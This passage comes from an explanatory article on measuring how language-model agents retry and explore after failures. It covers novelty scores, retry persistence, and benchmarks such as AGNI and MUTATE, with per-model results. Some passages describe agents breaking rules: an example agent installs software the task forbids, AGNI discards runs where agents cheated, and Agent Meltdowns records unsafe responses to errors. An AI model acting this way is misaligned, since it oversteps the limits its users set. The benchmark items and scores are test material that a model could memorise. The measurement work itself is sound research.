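Researchers can reduce this problem by designing tasks that a model can't solve from memory. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) scrambled two protein datasets. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced meaningful names in their tasks with arbitrary symbols. When they restored meaning by turning the task into cooking pasta, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stayed at 25%. Prior knowledge can therefore change how well an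 agent searches, though the effect varies by model.

### A nearest-neighbour score

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe novelty search, a method that evolves robot controllers by rewarding new behaviour and ignoring the goal. The first robots that try to walk simply fall over, and novelty search rewards a robot for falling in a new way. The novelty of a behaviour $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours in the reference set:

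$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour, and the researcher chooses $k$ by experiment. The reference set consists of the current population and an archive of past behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared.

The same formula works for an agent's attempts. Suppose an agent has to fetch a file, but the server refuses its requests and the mirror site is offline. A local backup has a good copy. Two attempts that use the same strategy are at distance 0. Direct download and the mirror are at distance 0.5 because both need the network, and the backup is at distance 1 from either. The table shows each attempt's score against all earlier attempts in the run.

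| Attempt | Strategy | Novelty, $k = 1$ | Novelty, $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct download | – | – |
| 2 | Direct download, longer time limit | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Mirror | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Direct download | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Mirror | 0 | 0.25 |
| 6 | Backup | 1 | 1 |

The first attempt has no score because there is nothing to compare it with, and the second has only one neighbour in either column. With $k = 2$, the fifth attempt scores 0.25 even though it repeats the third, because the agent had used the mirror only once before. To find out whether the agent has already tried a strategy, the analyst should set $k$ to 1. A larger $k$ makes the score less sensitive to a single wrong distance, but it counts the first repeat of a strategy as partly novel.

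An archive that stores only novel attempts would cause a similar problem. It would contain one direct download and one use of the mirror, so with $k = 2$ every further direct download would score 0.25, no matter how many the agent made. The reference set should include every earlier attempt so that the score reflects repetition.

Lehman and Stanley stress that the distance measure has to suit the domain. For example, a researcher can describe a walking robot's behaviour by its final position alone, so that all controllers that reach the same spot count as the same. Failed attempts often end in the same state, so a distance based on strategy suits them better.

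In experiments on maze and walking tasks, novelty search outperformed a search that rewarded progress towards the goal. The experiments evolved populations of controllers over many generations, so the result doesn't show that an agent should try the most novel option after a failure.

### Alternating between two failed strategies

Suppose another agent never finds the backup. It alternates between direct download and the mirror for 20 failed attempts, ten of each. The Shannon effective number is 2, and two different attempts chosen at random use different strategies with probability $100/190 \approx 0.53$. These are reasonable diversity scores, and the effective number is the same after 20 attempts as after two.

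Novelty with $k = 1$ is 0.5 for the second attempt and 0 for every attempt from the third onwards. The diversity scores correctly show that the agent uses two strategies equally often, but only novelty shows that it tried nothing new after its second attempt. The analyst should report novelty for each attempt, because an average would not distinguish an agent that tries a new strategy early and then gets stuck from one that gets stuck first and then finds a new strategy.

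### Breaking the assumption behind a successful run

Many agent tests reveal little about retries because the agent's first approach often works. Singh and colleagues built a pipeline, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), that takes a terminal task an agent can solve and breaks an assumption behind a successful run, so that a usual approach stops working. "Novelty" in the name refers to the change in the environment, not to the novelty of an attempt.

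GPT-5.5 performs every role in the pipeline that requires a language model:

1. It tries each original task eight times, and the pipeline keeps the task if at least one run succeeds.
2. It reads those runs and lists the unstated assumptions on which they rely, for example that a certain folder is writable.
3. It proposes changes that would break one of the assumptions. A change can affect what the agent observes, which tools it can use, which actions the environment permits or how the environment responds.
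4. It makes the change and writes a new reference solution, leaving the instruction and the success criterion as they were.

The pipeline then checks that the task is still solvable and that the change matters. The new reference solution must succeed and the original one must fail. GPT-5.5 must also solve the altered task in at least one of eight fresh runs. Every successful run must show that the agent adapted to the change, and the pipeline rejects the task if the agent tried to cheat in any run.

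In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background. Runs on the original task used nohup, a program that keeps a process going after the terminal closes. The altered environment contains a script that intercepts calls to nohup and blocks the server from starting, although the server would still start without nohup. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the log, identified the obstacle, started the server directly and passed all the tests. In another, the same model kept trying launch commands that used nohup, and it failed.

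An obstacle can also block a route without triggering an error. In a task about counting error messages, the altered environment stored the log files in a different text encoding, so ordinary searches found no matches. One GPT-5.5 run identified the zero counts as suspicious, but repeated the searches without accounting for the encoding and submitted the wrong counts.

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on 345 pairs of original and altered tasks from three sources. Each model attempted each task five times with the same scaffold and a limit of 32 turns. Average success was lower on the altered tasks, falling from 84.1% to 53.4% on 140 pairs from Endless Terminals, from 63.6% to 37.6% on 118 pairs from TB-Lite, and from 56.2% to 39.8% on 87 pairs from Terminal-Bench 2. They call this difference the adaptation gap.

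The altered tasks were built around GPT-5.5's habits, but they affected the other models too. Across models and task sources, 90.7% to 99.0% of runs on altered tasks interacted with the changed component. When the instruction stated what had changed but not how to respond, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of the gap on the Endless Terminals tasks. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working out during the run what had changed.

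### Retry prevalence and retry persistence

To study behaviour after the change, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label every turn in the runs on the 140 altered Endless Terminals tasks by its purpose, such as inspecting, diagnosing, retrying or revising. Here a retry is a single turn, not a whole attempt.

Retry prevalence is the share of runs that contain at least one retry. Retry persistence is the probability that a retry is followed immediately by another:

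$$P(\text{Retry}_{t+1} \mid \text{Retry}_t)$$

The researchers calculate persistence from the turns after evidence of the change first becomes visible. The table lists the models by their success on the altered tasks.

| Model | Retry prevalence (%) | Retry persistence (%) | Success on altered tasks (%) | Adaptation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.1 | 6 | 74.7 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8 | 9 | 74.5 | 22.5 |
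| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.4 | 10 | 74.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2 | 50 | 61.9 | 32.6 |
| Grok-4.20 | 40.7 | 45 | 35.5 | 36.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8 | 40 | 29.4 | 49.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 28.1 | 35 | 23.6 | 40.9 |

Kimi-2.6 and GPT-5.4-mini retry in similar shares of their runs, 18.1% and 15.2%. But after a retry, Kimi-2.6 retries again on the next turn only 6% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-5.4-mini. If these rates stayed constant after each retry, a series of retries would average 1.06 turns for Kimi-2.6 and 2 turns for GPT-5.4-mini. Kimi-2.6 also has a smaller adaptation gap, 18.0 points compared with 32.6, which suggests that a single retry does little harm if the agent then does something else.

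The three models with persistence of 10% or less all succeed on about 74% or 75% of altered runs, and the four with 35% or more succeed less often. The pattern does not hold among those four, where GPT-5.4-mini has both the highest persistence and the highest success rate. Seven models are too few to establish that persistence lowers success, and weaker models could both retry more and fail more for other reasons.

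The gap also needs careful interpretation because it depends on how often a model succeeds on the original tasks. GPT-5.5 has the lowest retry prevalence, yet its gap is larger than Kimi-2.6's. The two models do equally well on the altered tasks, but GPT-5.5 succeeded in 97.0% of runs on the original tasks, against 92.7% for Kimi-2.6.

A few runs with long streaks of retries can also dominate persistence. GPT-5.4-mini made 700 runs on these tasks, of which about 106 contained a retry. If each of the 106 contained two retries in a row, persistence would be 50%. It would also be about 50% if 100 of them contained one retry each and the other six contained 19 in a row each. An engineer would respond differently to a common short delay than to a rare long loop, so the distribution of streak lengths is also worth reporting.

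Because persistence compares consecutive turns, it also misses retries separated by other actions. An agent that reads the log after every failed call and then makes the same call again has a persistence of 0. Grouping the turns into attempts and then comparing each attempt with all earlier ones would reveal this repetition.

### Recognising, diagnosing and revising

Singh and colleagues also recorded how far each run got in dealing with the change. An agent recognises the change when it treats the evidence as unexpected. It diagnoses the change when it identifies the cause well enough to guide a response, and it revises its strategy when it gets past the obstacle with a different method.

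| Stage reached (% of runs) | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Diagnosed | 78.5 | 55.3 |
| Revised | 77.5 | 47.1 |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised about equally often that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 then nearly always found the cause and got past it, while Grok-4.20 often did not. Even after a diagnosis, Grok-4.20's next step was a retry 14% of the time and a revision 31% of the time, compared with 5% and 71% for GPT-5.5.

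When agents revised their strategy, they also succeeded more often if they had first diagnosed the failure. Grok-4.20 succeeded in 64% of runs in which it revised after a diagnosis and 20% of those in which it revised without one. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96% and 68%. Diagnosis may not explain the whole difference, because some obstacles may be easier both to diagnose and to overcome.

The models also ran under different settings. GPT-5.5 used high reasoning effort, so it generated more reasoning before acting, while Grok-4.20 ran without reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini's success on altered tasks rose from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high effort, so the comparison doesn't isolate a difference between the models themselves.

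### Limits of labels from a model

GPT-5.5 designed the altered tasks, labelled the runs and was one of the seven models under test. It may identify its own way of solving a task more readily than another model's. For labelling, it was also given a description of the change and whether the run had succeeded. It was instructed not to treat either alone as proof that an agent had recognised or diagnosed anything, but the labels could still have the same bias as those in *Agent-Diff*.

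Another limitation is that the labels can only be based on an agent's visible reasoning, commands and outputs, so an agent that diagnoses a problem without writing the diagnosis down may seem not to have diagnosed it. The description of the labelling method includes no comparison with human coders. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't fully remove biases from model-assisted construction and evaluation.

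The study's labels also miss failed attempts that use a new strategy. Such an attempt is not a retry, but it doesn't count as reaching the revised stage either, because that requires getting past the obstacle. The published figures therefore show how often agents repeated themselves and how often they recovered, but not how many new strategies they tried without success.

### Redundant moves on a map

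If researchers know every state an agent can reach, they can detect repetition without a judge. Park and colleagues do this with an agent that moves around a partly hidden grid. The agent must find tasks on the map and complete them in a valid order, and it learns what a cell contains only by entering it. Entering a new cell or completing an available task counts as progress.

At each step, the researchers work out which destinations would be useful. If no task is available, these are the unexplored cells; if the final task is available, the only useful destination is its location. A move that brings the agent no closer to any useful destination is an error. Under this rule alone, an agent halfway between two unexplored cells could walk back and forth forever without making an error, because each move would bring it closer to one of them.

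When there are several useful destinations, a second rule deals with this. It uses a stale score, which covers the moves since the agent last made progress:

$$S_t = c_t + e_t + n_t$$

- $c_t$ is the number of independent loops in the agent's path. It equals the number of different connections used, minus the number of different cells visited, plus 1.
- $e_t$ counts each use of a connection beyond the second.
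- $n_t$ counts each visit to a cell beyond the second.

A move is an error if it raises the stale score. The score allows two uses of each connection and two visits to each cell before it rises. This allowance comes from the mathematics of exploring unknown maps, where even an optimal explorer may have to cross each connection twice. Suppose an agent paces between two neighbouring cells that it has already explored, and the starting cell counts as one visit. After the first two moves the score is still 0. The third move uses the connection a third time and raises the score to 1. The fourth uses it again and visits the starting cell a third time, which raises the score to 3. The third and fourth moves are therefore errors, as is every further move between the two cells.

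Across 13 models, the success rate fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the exploration error, the share of errors among steps that required or allowed exploration. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.947 and so accounted for nearly all the variation between models. For errors in using what the agent already knew, $R^2$ was only 0.006. Park and colleagues explain that the strong result partly reflects the design, since an agent can't complete tasks that it never finds. The data cover whole runs, not only moves after a failure, and every model ran at a sampling temperature of 0, which may favour loops.

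Some repetition may occur because agents lose track of earlier moves. When Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 an explicit record of the map and its tasks, its exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053 and its success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) has agents search a partly hidden canvas for the strokes of a digit and reports a simpler measure, the revisit rate, which is the share of moves that return to a place already visited. On the easier level, giving Gemini-3.6-Flash a grid map instead of a written description of its state reduced its revisit rate from 16.3% to 6.1%. But even with a map, GPT-5.6-Terra had a revisit rate of 46.1% on the harder level. The revisit rate also counts necessary backtracking from dead ends, which the stale score allows for.

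The Loop Ratio in *TIDE* is the share of actions that belong to a cycle repeated immediately after itself. On FrozenLake, a grid puzzle, it was 32.0% for the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 0% for DeepSeek-V3.2. However, in a terminal, the agent that alternates between direct download and the mirror would also score 0%, because each failed call leaves the state unchanged and forms its own cycle, and no two consecutive cycles are the same.

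The stale score would detect the alternation. It would also penalise the first attempt at a new strategy if that attempt fails without changing anything, because returning to the same state closes a loop. An analyst could avoid this by counting the first failure of each strategy as progress, since it rules out an option, but someone would again have to decide which attempts use the same strategy.

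### When repetition is right

Repeating a failed action is sometimes the best response, for example after an error that Woo and colleagues classify as transient. An agent may also repeat a command after the situation has changed. If it installs the missing PDF engine and then runs the converter exactly as before, the second call no longer relies on the failed assumption.

Repetition can also provide information. Karim and Keon tested five language models on a simulated laboratory search with noisy measurements, where a high reading could reflect a good candidate or chance. Retesting a candidate was often sensible, but the agents judged poorly how often to do it. Three models spent most of their budget on repeat tests, and one trusted single readings too readily on the artificial data. A list of untried candidates made the three models retest less. The agents were retesting promising results,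 not retrying after a failure, but an agent with an unreliable test suite faces a similar choice.

*LAMB* (2026) offers a test for many of these cases. An action is redundant only if it reveals no new information, changes nothing relevant to the task and meets no precondition for a later step. Its "failed retry" category covers actions that pursue the same unachieved objective without addressing the cause of the failure. Repeating the same command can be legitimate, for example when an agent waits several times in a row, picks up a second object or looks again after something has changed.

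*LAMB* judges redundancy only from what was known before the action. *Efficient Agents* (2025) instead tells a judge to look at the result. Identical steps that add nothing are "real loops", while similar strategies that bring further progress are "benign repetitions" and get a slight penalty at most. Judging by results is easier, but the *LAMB* rule is better for evaluating decisions, because judging by results can penalize a sensible retry that happened to fail or excuse a pointless one that happened to coincide with the server's recovery.

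Even a justified retry loses value with repetition. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that an error is temporary, in which case each retry would succeed half the time. Otherwise no retry will ever work. After $n$ failed retries, the probability that the error is temporary is

$$P(\text{temporary} \mid n) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5^n}{0.5 \times 0.5^n + 0.5} = \frac{1}{1 + 2^n}$$

The chance that the next retry succeeds is half of this, which is 25% for the first retry, 17% for the second, 10% for the third and below 6% for the fourth. A metric could therefore allow one or two retries after a timeout and count the rest as repetition. The exact number would depend on how often such errors clear in the environment and how long the agent waits. After a permission error, the metric would allow no retries unless something had changed.

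An analyst can combine these ideas by counting an attempt as an unjustified retry only if it meets all of the following conditions:

- It uses a strategy that has already failed.
- Nothing relevant has changed since that failure.
- The agent has used up any allowance for temporary errors.
- The agent had no reason to expect the attempt to provide useful information.

It also helps to report first failures separately from repeated ones. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two trained agents, both of which made few invalid moves. The better agent's advantage came from repeating fewer failures, not from avoiding first failures. A plain error rate would not show most of that difference.

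Singh and colleagues used one of these allowances in a reward for training a small model, Qwen3-8B. The reward penalised a repeated command only if the environment hadn't changed in between. It also gave credit for up to two distinct new fixes after the agent had responded to a failure by declaring that it was diagnosing the problem or revising its approach. After training, the agent made such a declaration soon after a failure in 88.2% of cases, compared with 31.5% for a model rewarded only for completing tasks. But failed commands rose from 17.0% to 41.2% of its calls, and its success rate on altered tasks was 25.1% instead of 37.9%.

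## Coverage of the routes that could work

Coverage is the fraction of feasible strategies that the agent tries. It excludes attempts that are new to the agent but have no chance of reaching the goal.

Four strategies would produce report.pdf: installing the engine (A), the browser (B), the Python library (C) and the word processor (D). Agent Y tries B, C and D in its six continuations, so its coverage is 3/4. Agent X only calls the broken converter, so its coverage is 0. Y also used four strategies in total, but these were B, C, D and the broken converter, not A.

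The numerator depends on whether a strategy counts as reached when the agent tries it or only when the agent completes it. If Y exports the report and the browser then crashes, Y has tried B but not completed it. Counting every strategy tried measures which ideas an agent acts on, while counting only completed ones also measures how well it carries them out. The figures for X and Y count strategies tried.

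The denominator, the number of routes that could work, is harder to measure because logs record only the routes that agents tried. The total for the report.pdf task is known only because it is given in the example.

### Three sources for the denominator

The designers of a test can write the routes themselves and build the environment so that each one works. If the environment is a text game that accepts only the moves its designers foresaw, their list is complete. In a terminal, an agent can find routes that aren't on the list. If it sends the report to an online conversion service, a designer who listed only A to D has to ignore the success or add a fifth strategy. Ignoring it penalises the agent for an idea the designer didn't have, and adding it changes the score of every agent already tested.

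A planner can enumerate the routes instead. Abdelwahed and colleagues call a cell of their behaviour space valid if it contains at least one valid plan. Their planner excludes each cell after finding a plan there, so running it until no plans remain outside the excluded cells gives the total number of valid cells, which can serve as the denominator for coverage.

For report.pdf, suppose the features are the software that writes the PDF and whether the plan installs anything. They give 4 × 2 = 8 cells, all valid except the converter's engine without installation. But three of the seven valid cells contain only padded plans, such as installing the engine and then printing from the browser anyway. With all seven in the denominator, Y's coverage would be 3/7.

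The planner's cost limit can exclude the padded plans. If every plan must include reading the source and checking the result, A to D each take four actions and the padded plans take at least five. A limit of four therefore leaves exactly four cells, and a limit of three leaves none.

Even then, the count is exact only for the formal model that the planner searches, which lists what each action needs and changes. Writing such a model for everything a terminal can do isn't practical. If the model omits the online conversion service, the denominator leaves out the routes that use it.

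The remaining option is to pool the strategies that many agents and people find, run each one to confirm that it works, and use the pool as the denominator. This needs no formal model and can include routes that no designer foresaw, but the pool contains only what somebody has tried. Pooling X and Y gives B, C and D, so Y scores 3/3. Agent Z installed the engine in one of its twelve continuations. Adding Z to the pool brings in A and lowers Y's score to 3/4, although Y did nothing differently.

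Coverage scores from different pools are not comparable. Agents with similar training may overlook the same strategies, and adding more such agents to the pool wouldn't reveal the missing ones. Including people makes shared omissions less likely.

### Permitted and forbidden routes

Because the report.pdf task forbids strategy A, a single score over all four strategies rewards an agent for breaking the rule.

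| Agent | All feasible strategies | Permitted (B, C, D) | Forbidden (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, 6 continuations | 0/4 | 0/3 | 0/1 |
| Y, 6 continuations | 3/4 | 3/3 | 0/1 |
| Z, 12 continuations | 4/4 | 3/3 | 1/1 |

Z beats Y in the first column only because it installed the engine. A single score can also hide a violation. An agent that reached A, B and C would score 3/4, the same as Y, even though it broke the rule and missed the word processor. Leaving A out of the calculation would stop rewarding the violation but would also hide it. The analyst should report coverage of permitted and forbidden strategies separately, since high coverage is usually welcome for the first and a warning for the second.

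Z also made twice as many attempts as Y. Six of Z's attempts, chosen at random, would cover an average of 2.18 of the three permitted strategies, or 73%, compared with 100% for Y. For forbidden strategies, the analyst should also report how often the agent used them, because an agent that installs the engine once in twelve attempts has the same coverage, 1/1, as one that installs it every time.

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect support for separate scores. It exposed agents to harmless simulated errors, such as missing files and unavailable web pages, and recorded unsafe responses. Relative to error-free runs of the same task, runs with unsafe behaviour were longer on average than the other runs with errors. The paper interprets this as a sign that unsafe behaviour goes with more exploration.

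These runs concern behaviour after a failure, but Jha and colleagues measured the number of steps, which doesn't show how many approaches an agent tried or how many would have worked. A run can also be long because the agent is stuck. The finding is a reason not to assume that wider search is always better, but it doesn't show that agents with higher coverage break more rules.

### How success cuts the record short

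Since a run normally ends when the agent reaches its goal, a skilled agent can have lower coverage than a clumsy one.

Suppose three agents all know B, C and D. Each chooses among them at random, never repeats a failed strategy and stops at its first success. They differ only in skill: a strategy works for the first agent 90% of the time, for the second 50% and for the third 20%. If $s$ is that success rate, the expected number of strategies tried is

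$$1 + (1-s) + (1-s)^2$$

This gives averages of 1.11, 1.75 and 2.44 strategies, or 37%, 58% and 81% of the permitted strategies. The three agents can use the same strategies, but the least skilled has more than twice the coverage of the most skilled.

Comparing only the first attempt in each continuation avoids this distortion, but if an agent strongly favours one route, it may take many continuations to see it try another. If it chooses B 95% of the time, six continuations will all start with B about 74% of the time, even if the agent could use C and D well.

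A more direct remedy is to block each route after the agent uses it, then run the task again. The agent then has to find another route or fail.

### MUTATE

The benchmark MUTATE, from *Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2026), uses this method. It has ten scenarios set in a text-based environment similar to an escape room, where an agent moves between places, inspects objects, and collects, combines and uses tools. Six scenarios have one phase and four have two. Each phase is meant to have four paths that rely on different mechanisms, which makes 56 paths in all.

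In each phase, one path uses an obvious property of a tool, another achieves the same result by a different physical or chemical principle, and two are indirect, such as inferring a code. In a scenario about removing a beehive, the agent can put on protection and take the nest down, calm the bees with smoke, call experts using a phone number from a damaged flyer, or lure the swarm to a tree.

Each agent gets four trials per scenario. A trial ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of steps or repeats meaningless actions for 20 steps in a row. After a successful trial, the prompt for the next one forbids the action that completed the path. The agent sees only its last ten steps. In the main experiment, every model used greedy decoding, always choosing the most likely next token.

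Of the eight models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most paths, 30 of 56 (53.6%). GPT-5.4 found 27, and the two weakest models found 7 each. Four graduate students working under the same rules found an average of 44.75 paths (79.9%). The students came from the researchers' own laboratory and neighbouring groups, so their results show that people can do much better than these agents, but not how well people in general would do.

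These path counts include only successful runs, although an agent may have failed several times before it succeeded. They can also understate how many routes an agent knows. In a scenario with one phase, each trial can add at most one path, so an agent must succeed in all four trials to find all four paths. An agent that knows every route but fails one trial can't score above 3/4.

Greedy decoding could make this worse. A failed trial adds nothing to the list of forbidden actions, so the next trial starts from the same prompt and should in principle fail the same way. The researchers repeated the test three times on the four stronger models at a sampling temperature of 0.7. The average share of paths found changed by less than 4 percentage points for each model, which suggests that greedy decoding didn't lower the scores much. At this temperature, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 averaged 50.0%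 and 47.0%, too close for a firm ranking given the variation between runs.

The denominator also appears slightly too large, because the paper's catalogue lists only three paths for one phase of a scenario about a broken-down van. If the total is 55, the best model's share rises from 53.6% to 54.5%.

MUTATE also shows that a pooled denominator can leave out a path that works. In the Zombie Lab scenario, the agent has to get past an infected crowd by luring it away with noise, wearing a disguise that smells infected, going through a vent or using fire. In the main experiment, the four stronger models together found every path except the disguise. A denominator pooled from those runs would contain three paths, and Qwen3-235B, which found all three, would score 100% instead of 75%.

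### Mechanism shift failure

The researchers describe two errors that occurred in every model. In a mechanism shift failure, the agent finds one principle blocked but then tries other tools that rely on the same principle. In a cascade construction failure, it builds a useful tool but applies it directly to the obvious target when the solution requires an intermediate step.

One trial set in a laundry shows the first error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had already used detergent to loosen a rusted gate, so the prompt forbade that solution. The model then tried to push the gate with a rolling basket, and later to put detergent on a metal pipe. Both ideas still relied on leverage or lubrication. In its four trials, the model never used the passcode or moved a washing machine out of the way with a dolly, although either would have worked.

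If the test counted only completed paths, it couldn't distinguish a narrow search from an imaginative one that failed. Park, Baek and colleagues therefore include a separate measure in MUTATE, Divergence Momentum, for attempts that don't immediately succeed. A language-model judge scores each one for originality (how far it departs from an object's usual use), elaboration (how fully the agent explains the mechanism) and groundedness (whether the reasoning justifies the action). The measure scores attempts one at a time and doesn't count how many strategies they represent.

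The researchers checked the judge against two human annotators on 296 attempts. Its scores correlated with theirs at 0.62 for elaboration, 0.64 for groundedness and only 0.41 for originality, so small differences in originality scores mean little.

The researchers also tested two methods for helping agents search. EscapeAgent, an existing method, keeps a list of unsolved problems and proposes new actions whenever the agent finds a tool or a problem. Their own method, ReDNA, records failures by object. After repeated failures on one object, it prompts the model for two to four ideas without showing it the goal or the failures. It then uses the goal and the failures to choose among the ideas.

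| Model | Paths: basic agent | Paths: EscapeAgent | Paths: ReDNA | Originality: basic agent | Originality: EscapeAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 37 | 41 | 2.76 | 2.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27 | 35 | 38 | 2.65 | 2.54 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 34 | 36 | 2.76 | 2.65 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 13 | 23 | 29 | 2.26 | 2.21 |

With all four models, EscapeAgent found more paths but originality fell, and it took 14 to 19 more steps on average. The researchers conclude that it searched more widely within mechanisms the agent had already considered. That can't be the whole explanation, because the paths in a phase rely on different mechanisms, so an agent that completes more paths has used more mechanisms.

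Another possible explanation is how the originality score is calculated. An unusual idea that succeeds at once counts towards the number of paths but is excluded from the originality average. A method that takes more steps can also add many weak attempts, which lower the average. If ten failed attempts average 2.8 and ten more average 2.3, the overall average falls to 2.55, even if the agent also discovers a new path. EscapeAgent did make weak proposals, such as applying money to unrelated shelves.

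The fall in originality is also less consistent than it appears in the table. At a temperature of 0.7, it was clear for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but for Qwen3-235B it was smaller than the variation between runs, and for Llama-4-Maverick originality rose slightly. The number of paths still increased for all four models. Average originality can therefore fall when coverage rises, but it does not always do so.

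ReDNA found the most paths with every model. With GPT-5.4, the basic agent found 27 paths, a version with only the failure memory found 33, and the full method found 38. So keeping better track of failures accounts for about half of the gain with that model, and separating generating ideas from choosing among them accounts for the rest. The size of the gain is less certain for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which found 73.2% of the paths with ReDNA under greedy decoding but averaged 61.3% at the higher temperature.

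### What blocking changes

Blocking the routes an agent has already used shows what it can do without its preferred options, rather than what it tends to do. Both are useful to know, and they can differ widely. For example, an agent that prints from the browser 95% of the time might still find every permitted strategy when the routes it has used are blocked.

How a path is blocked also matters. MUTATE uses the prompt to forbid an action but doesn't change the environment, so the path the agent used would still work but is no longer allowed. The agent also learns from the prompt that it must find a different solution, which it wouldn't know after failing at an ordinary task. Because the prompt forbids only the final action, the agent may look for another way to complete the same mechanism, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with the detergent.

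Changing the environment avoids giving the agent this hint, but it can block too much. For example, disabling the network to stop a direct download makes the mirror site unreachable too. The agent may also spend much of the next run working out what has changed, so the result would partly measure its skill at diagnosis.

In the report.pdf task, the analyst could remove the browser, then the library, then the word processor, each after the agent has used it. Only the forbidden installation is then left, so the agent should stop and tell the user. An agent that still completes the task has broken the rule. Because this last stage tests obedience, the analyst should exclude it from the coverage of permitted strategies.

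### Estimating strategies an agent hasn't shown

Without blocking, an analyst can still estimate how much of an agent's repertoire the sample has missed. The repertoire is the set of strategies the agent would use at least occasionally in the same situation. If many strategies have appeared only once, the agent probably has others that haven't appeared yet.

Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, worked out this idea for animals, crediting Alan Turing with the central formula. In a random sample of $N$ animals, let $n_1$ be the number of species that appear exactly once. The chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is approximately

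$$\frac{n_1}{N}$$

To see why, replace animals with attempts and let $p_u$ be the probability that an attempt uses strategy $u$. The expected number of strategies that appear exactly once is

$$E[n_1] = N \sum_u p_u (1-p_u)^{N-1}$$

The sum is the probability that the last of the $N$ attempts uses a strategy that none of the others used. The ratio $n_1/N$ therefore estimates how often a new attempt uses a new strategy.

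Y used the converter and the word processor once each, so the estimated chance that its next continuation shows a new strategy is 2/6, or 33%. The four strategies already seen should therefore account for about 67% of its future attempts. Ecologists also call this second figure "coverage", but it describes how often the agent will repeat known strategies rather than how many of the feasible strategies it has tried.

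Good notes that the method is more reliable when $n_1$ is large, and an $n_1$ of 2 is very small. The estimate for X is 0 because its only strategy appeared six times. That doesn't show that X has no alternatives, since an agent with a 20% chance of trying something other than the converter on each attempt would still retry the converter six times in a row about 26% of the time.

The Chao1 estimator goes a step further and estimates the total number of strategies. As Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, recount, Anne Chao published the formula in 1984 for estimating a number of classes, and ecologists later adopted it for counting species. If $S_{\text{obs}}$ strategies have appeared, $n_1$ of them once and $n_2$ of them twice, the estimate is

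$$\hat S = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{n_1^2}{2n_2}$$

For Y this is $4 + 2^2/(2 \times 2) = 5$, so the estimate is that Y has one strategy it hasn't shown.

*Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* sets out the reasoning behind the formula. Suppose strategy $u$ appears $\lambda_u$ times on average in a sample of this size, and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events. If $n_0$ is the number of strategies that don't appear, then

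$$E[n_0] = \sum_u e^{-\lambda_u}, \qquad E[n_1] = \sum_u \lambda_u e^{-\lambda_u}, \qquad E[n_2] = \sum_u \frac{\lambda_u^2}{2} e^{-\lambda_u}$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a general rule about sums of products, then gives

$$E[n_0] \ge \frac{E[n_1]^2}{2\,E[n_2]}$$

Chao's formula replaces the expected values with the observed counts. The result is an estimated lower bound, because an agent could have any number of strategies so rare that a small sample gives no sign of them. The bound on the expected values is exact when all strategies are equally common.

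With six attempts, even the lower bound is unstable. If one of Y's two browser attempts had used installation instead, four strategies would have appeared once and one twice. The lower bound would rise from 5 to $5 + 16/2 = 13$, and the estimated chance of a new strategy would rise from 33% to 67%.

Neither formula estimates how many routes exist. Y's estimated total of 5 includes the broken converter, and the unseen fifth strategy might not work either, so dividing Y's three successful strategies by 5 would not give its coverage. Counting only the feasible strategies in the sample helps a little. B and C each appeared twice and D once, so the estimate is $3 + 1/4 = 3.25$ feasible strategies in Y's repertoire. But if Y would never install software, A isn't in its repertoire, and sampling more continuations from Y would never reveal it.

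Both formulas also assume that the attempts are independent. Continuations from the same saved state can meet this condition, but successive attempts in one run usually don't. Suppose an agent knows four strategies and never repeats one that has failed. After all four have failed, Good's formula gives the chance of a new strategy as 4/4, or 100%, but the true chance is 0. Trials that block used routes cause the same problem, because no completed route can appear twice.

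If the analyst has several independent runs, a variant called Chao2 can use more than the first attempt in each. It records only whether a strategy appears in a run, and replaces $n_1$ and $n_2$ with the numbers of strategies that appear in exactly one run and exactly two runs. It multiplies the added term by $(T-1)/T$, where $T$ is the number of runs. Chao and Colwell explain that the sampling units (here, the runs) have to be independent, but the individual animals within them don't, so attempts within a run may influence one another. Each strategy must still have the same chance of appearing in every run, so the runs should share a task, a starting state and a scaffold.

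## Random variety and variety that serves the goal

An agent may try different strategies because it is reacting to an obstacle, or only because a language model picks its words partly at random. Both causes can produce the same diversity score. To tell them apart, an analyst needs extra runs that change only the randomness, only the obstacle or only the goal.

### What temperature changes

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The softmax formula turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities after dividing them by the sampling temperature $T$:

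$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

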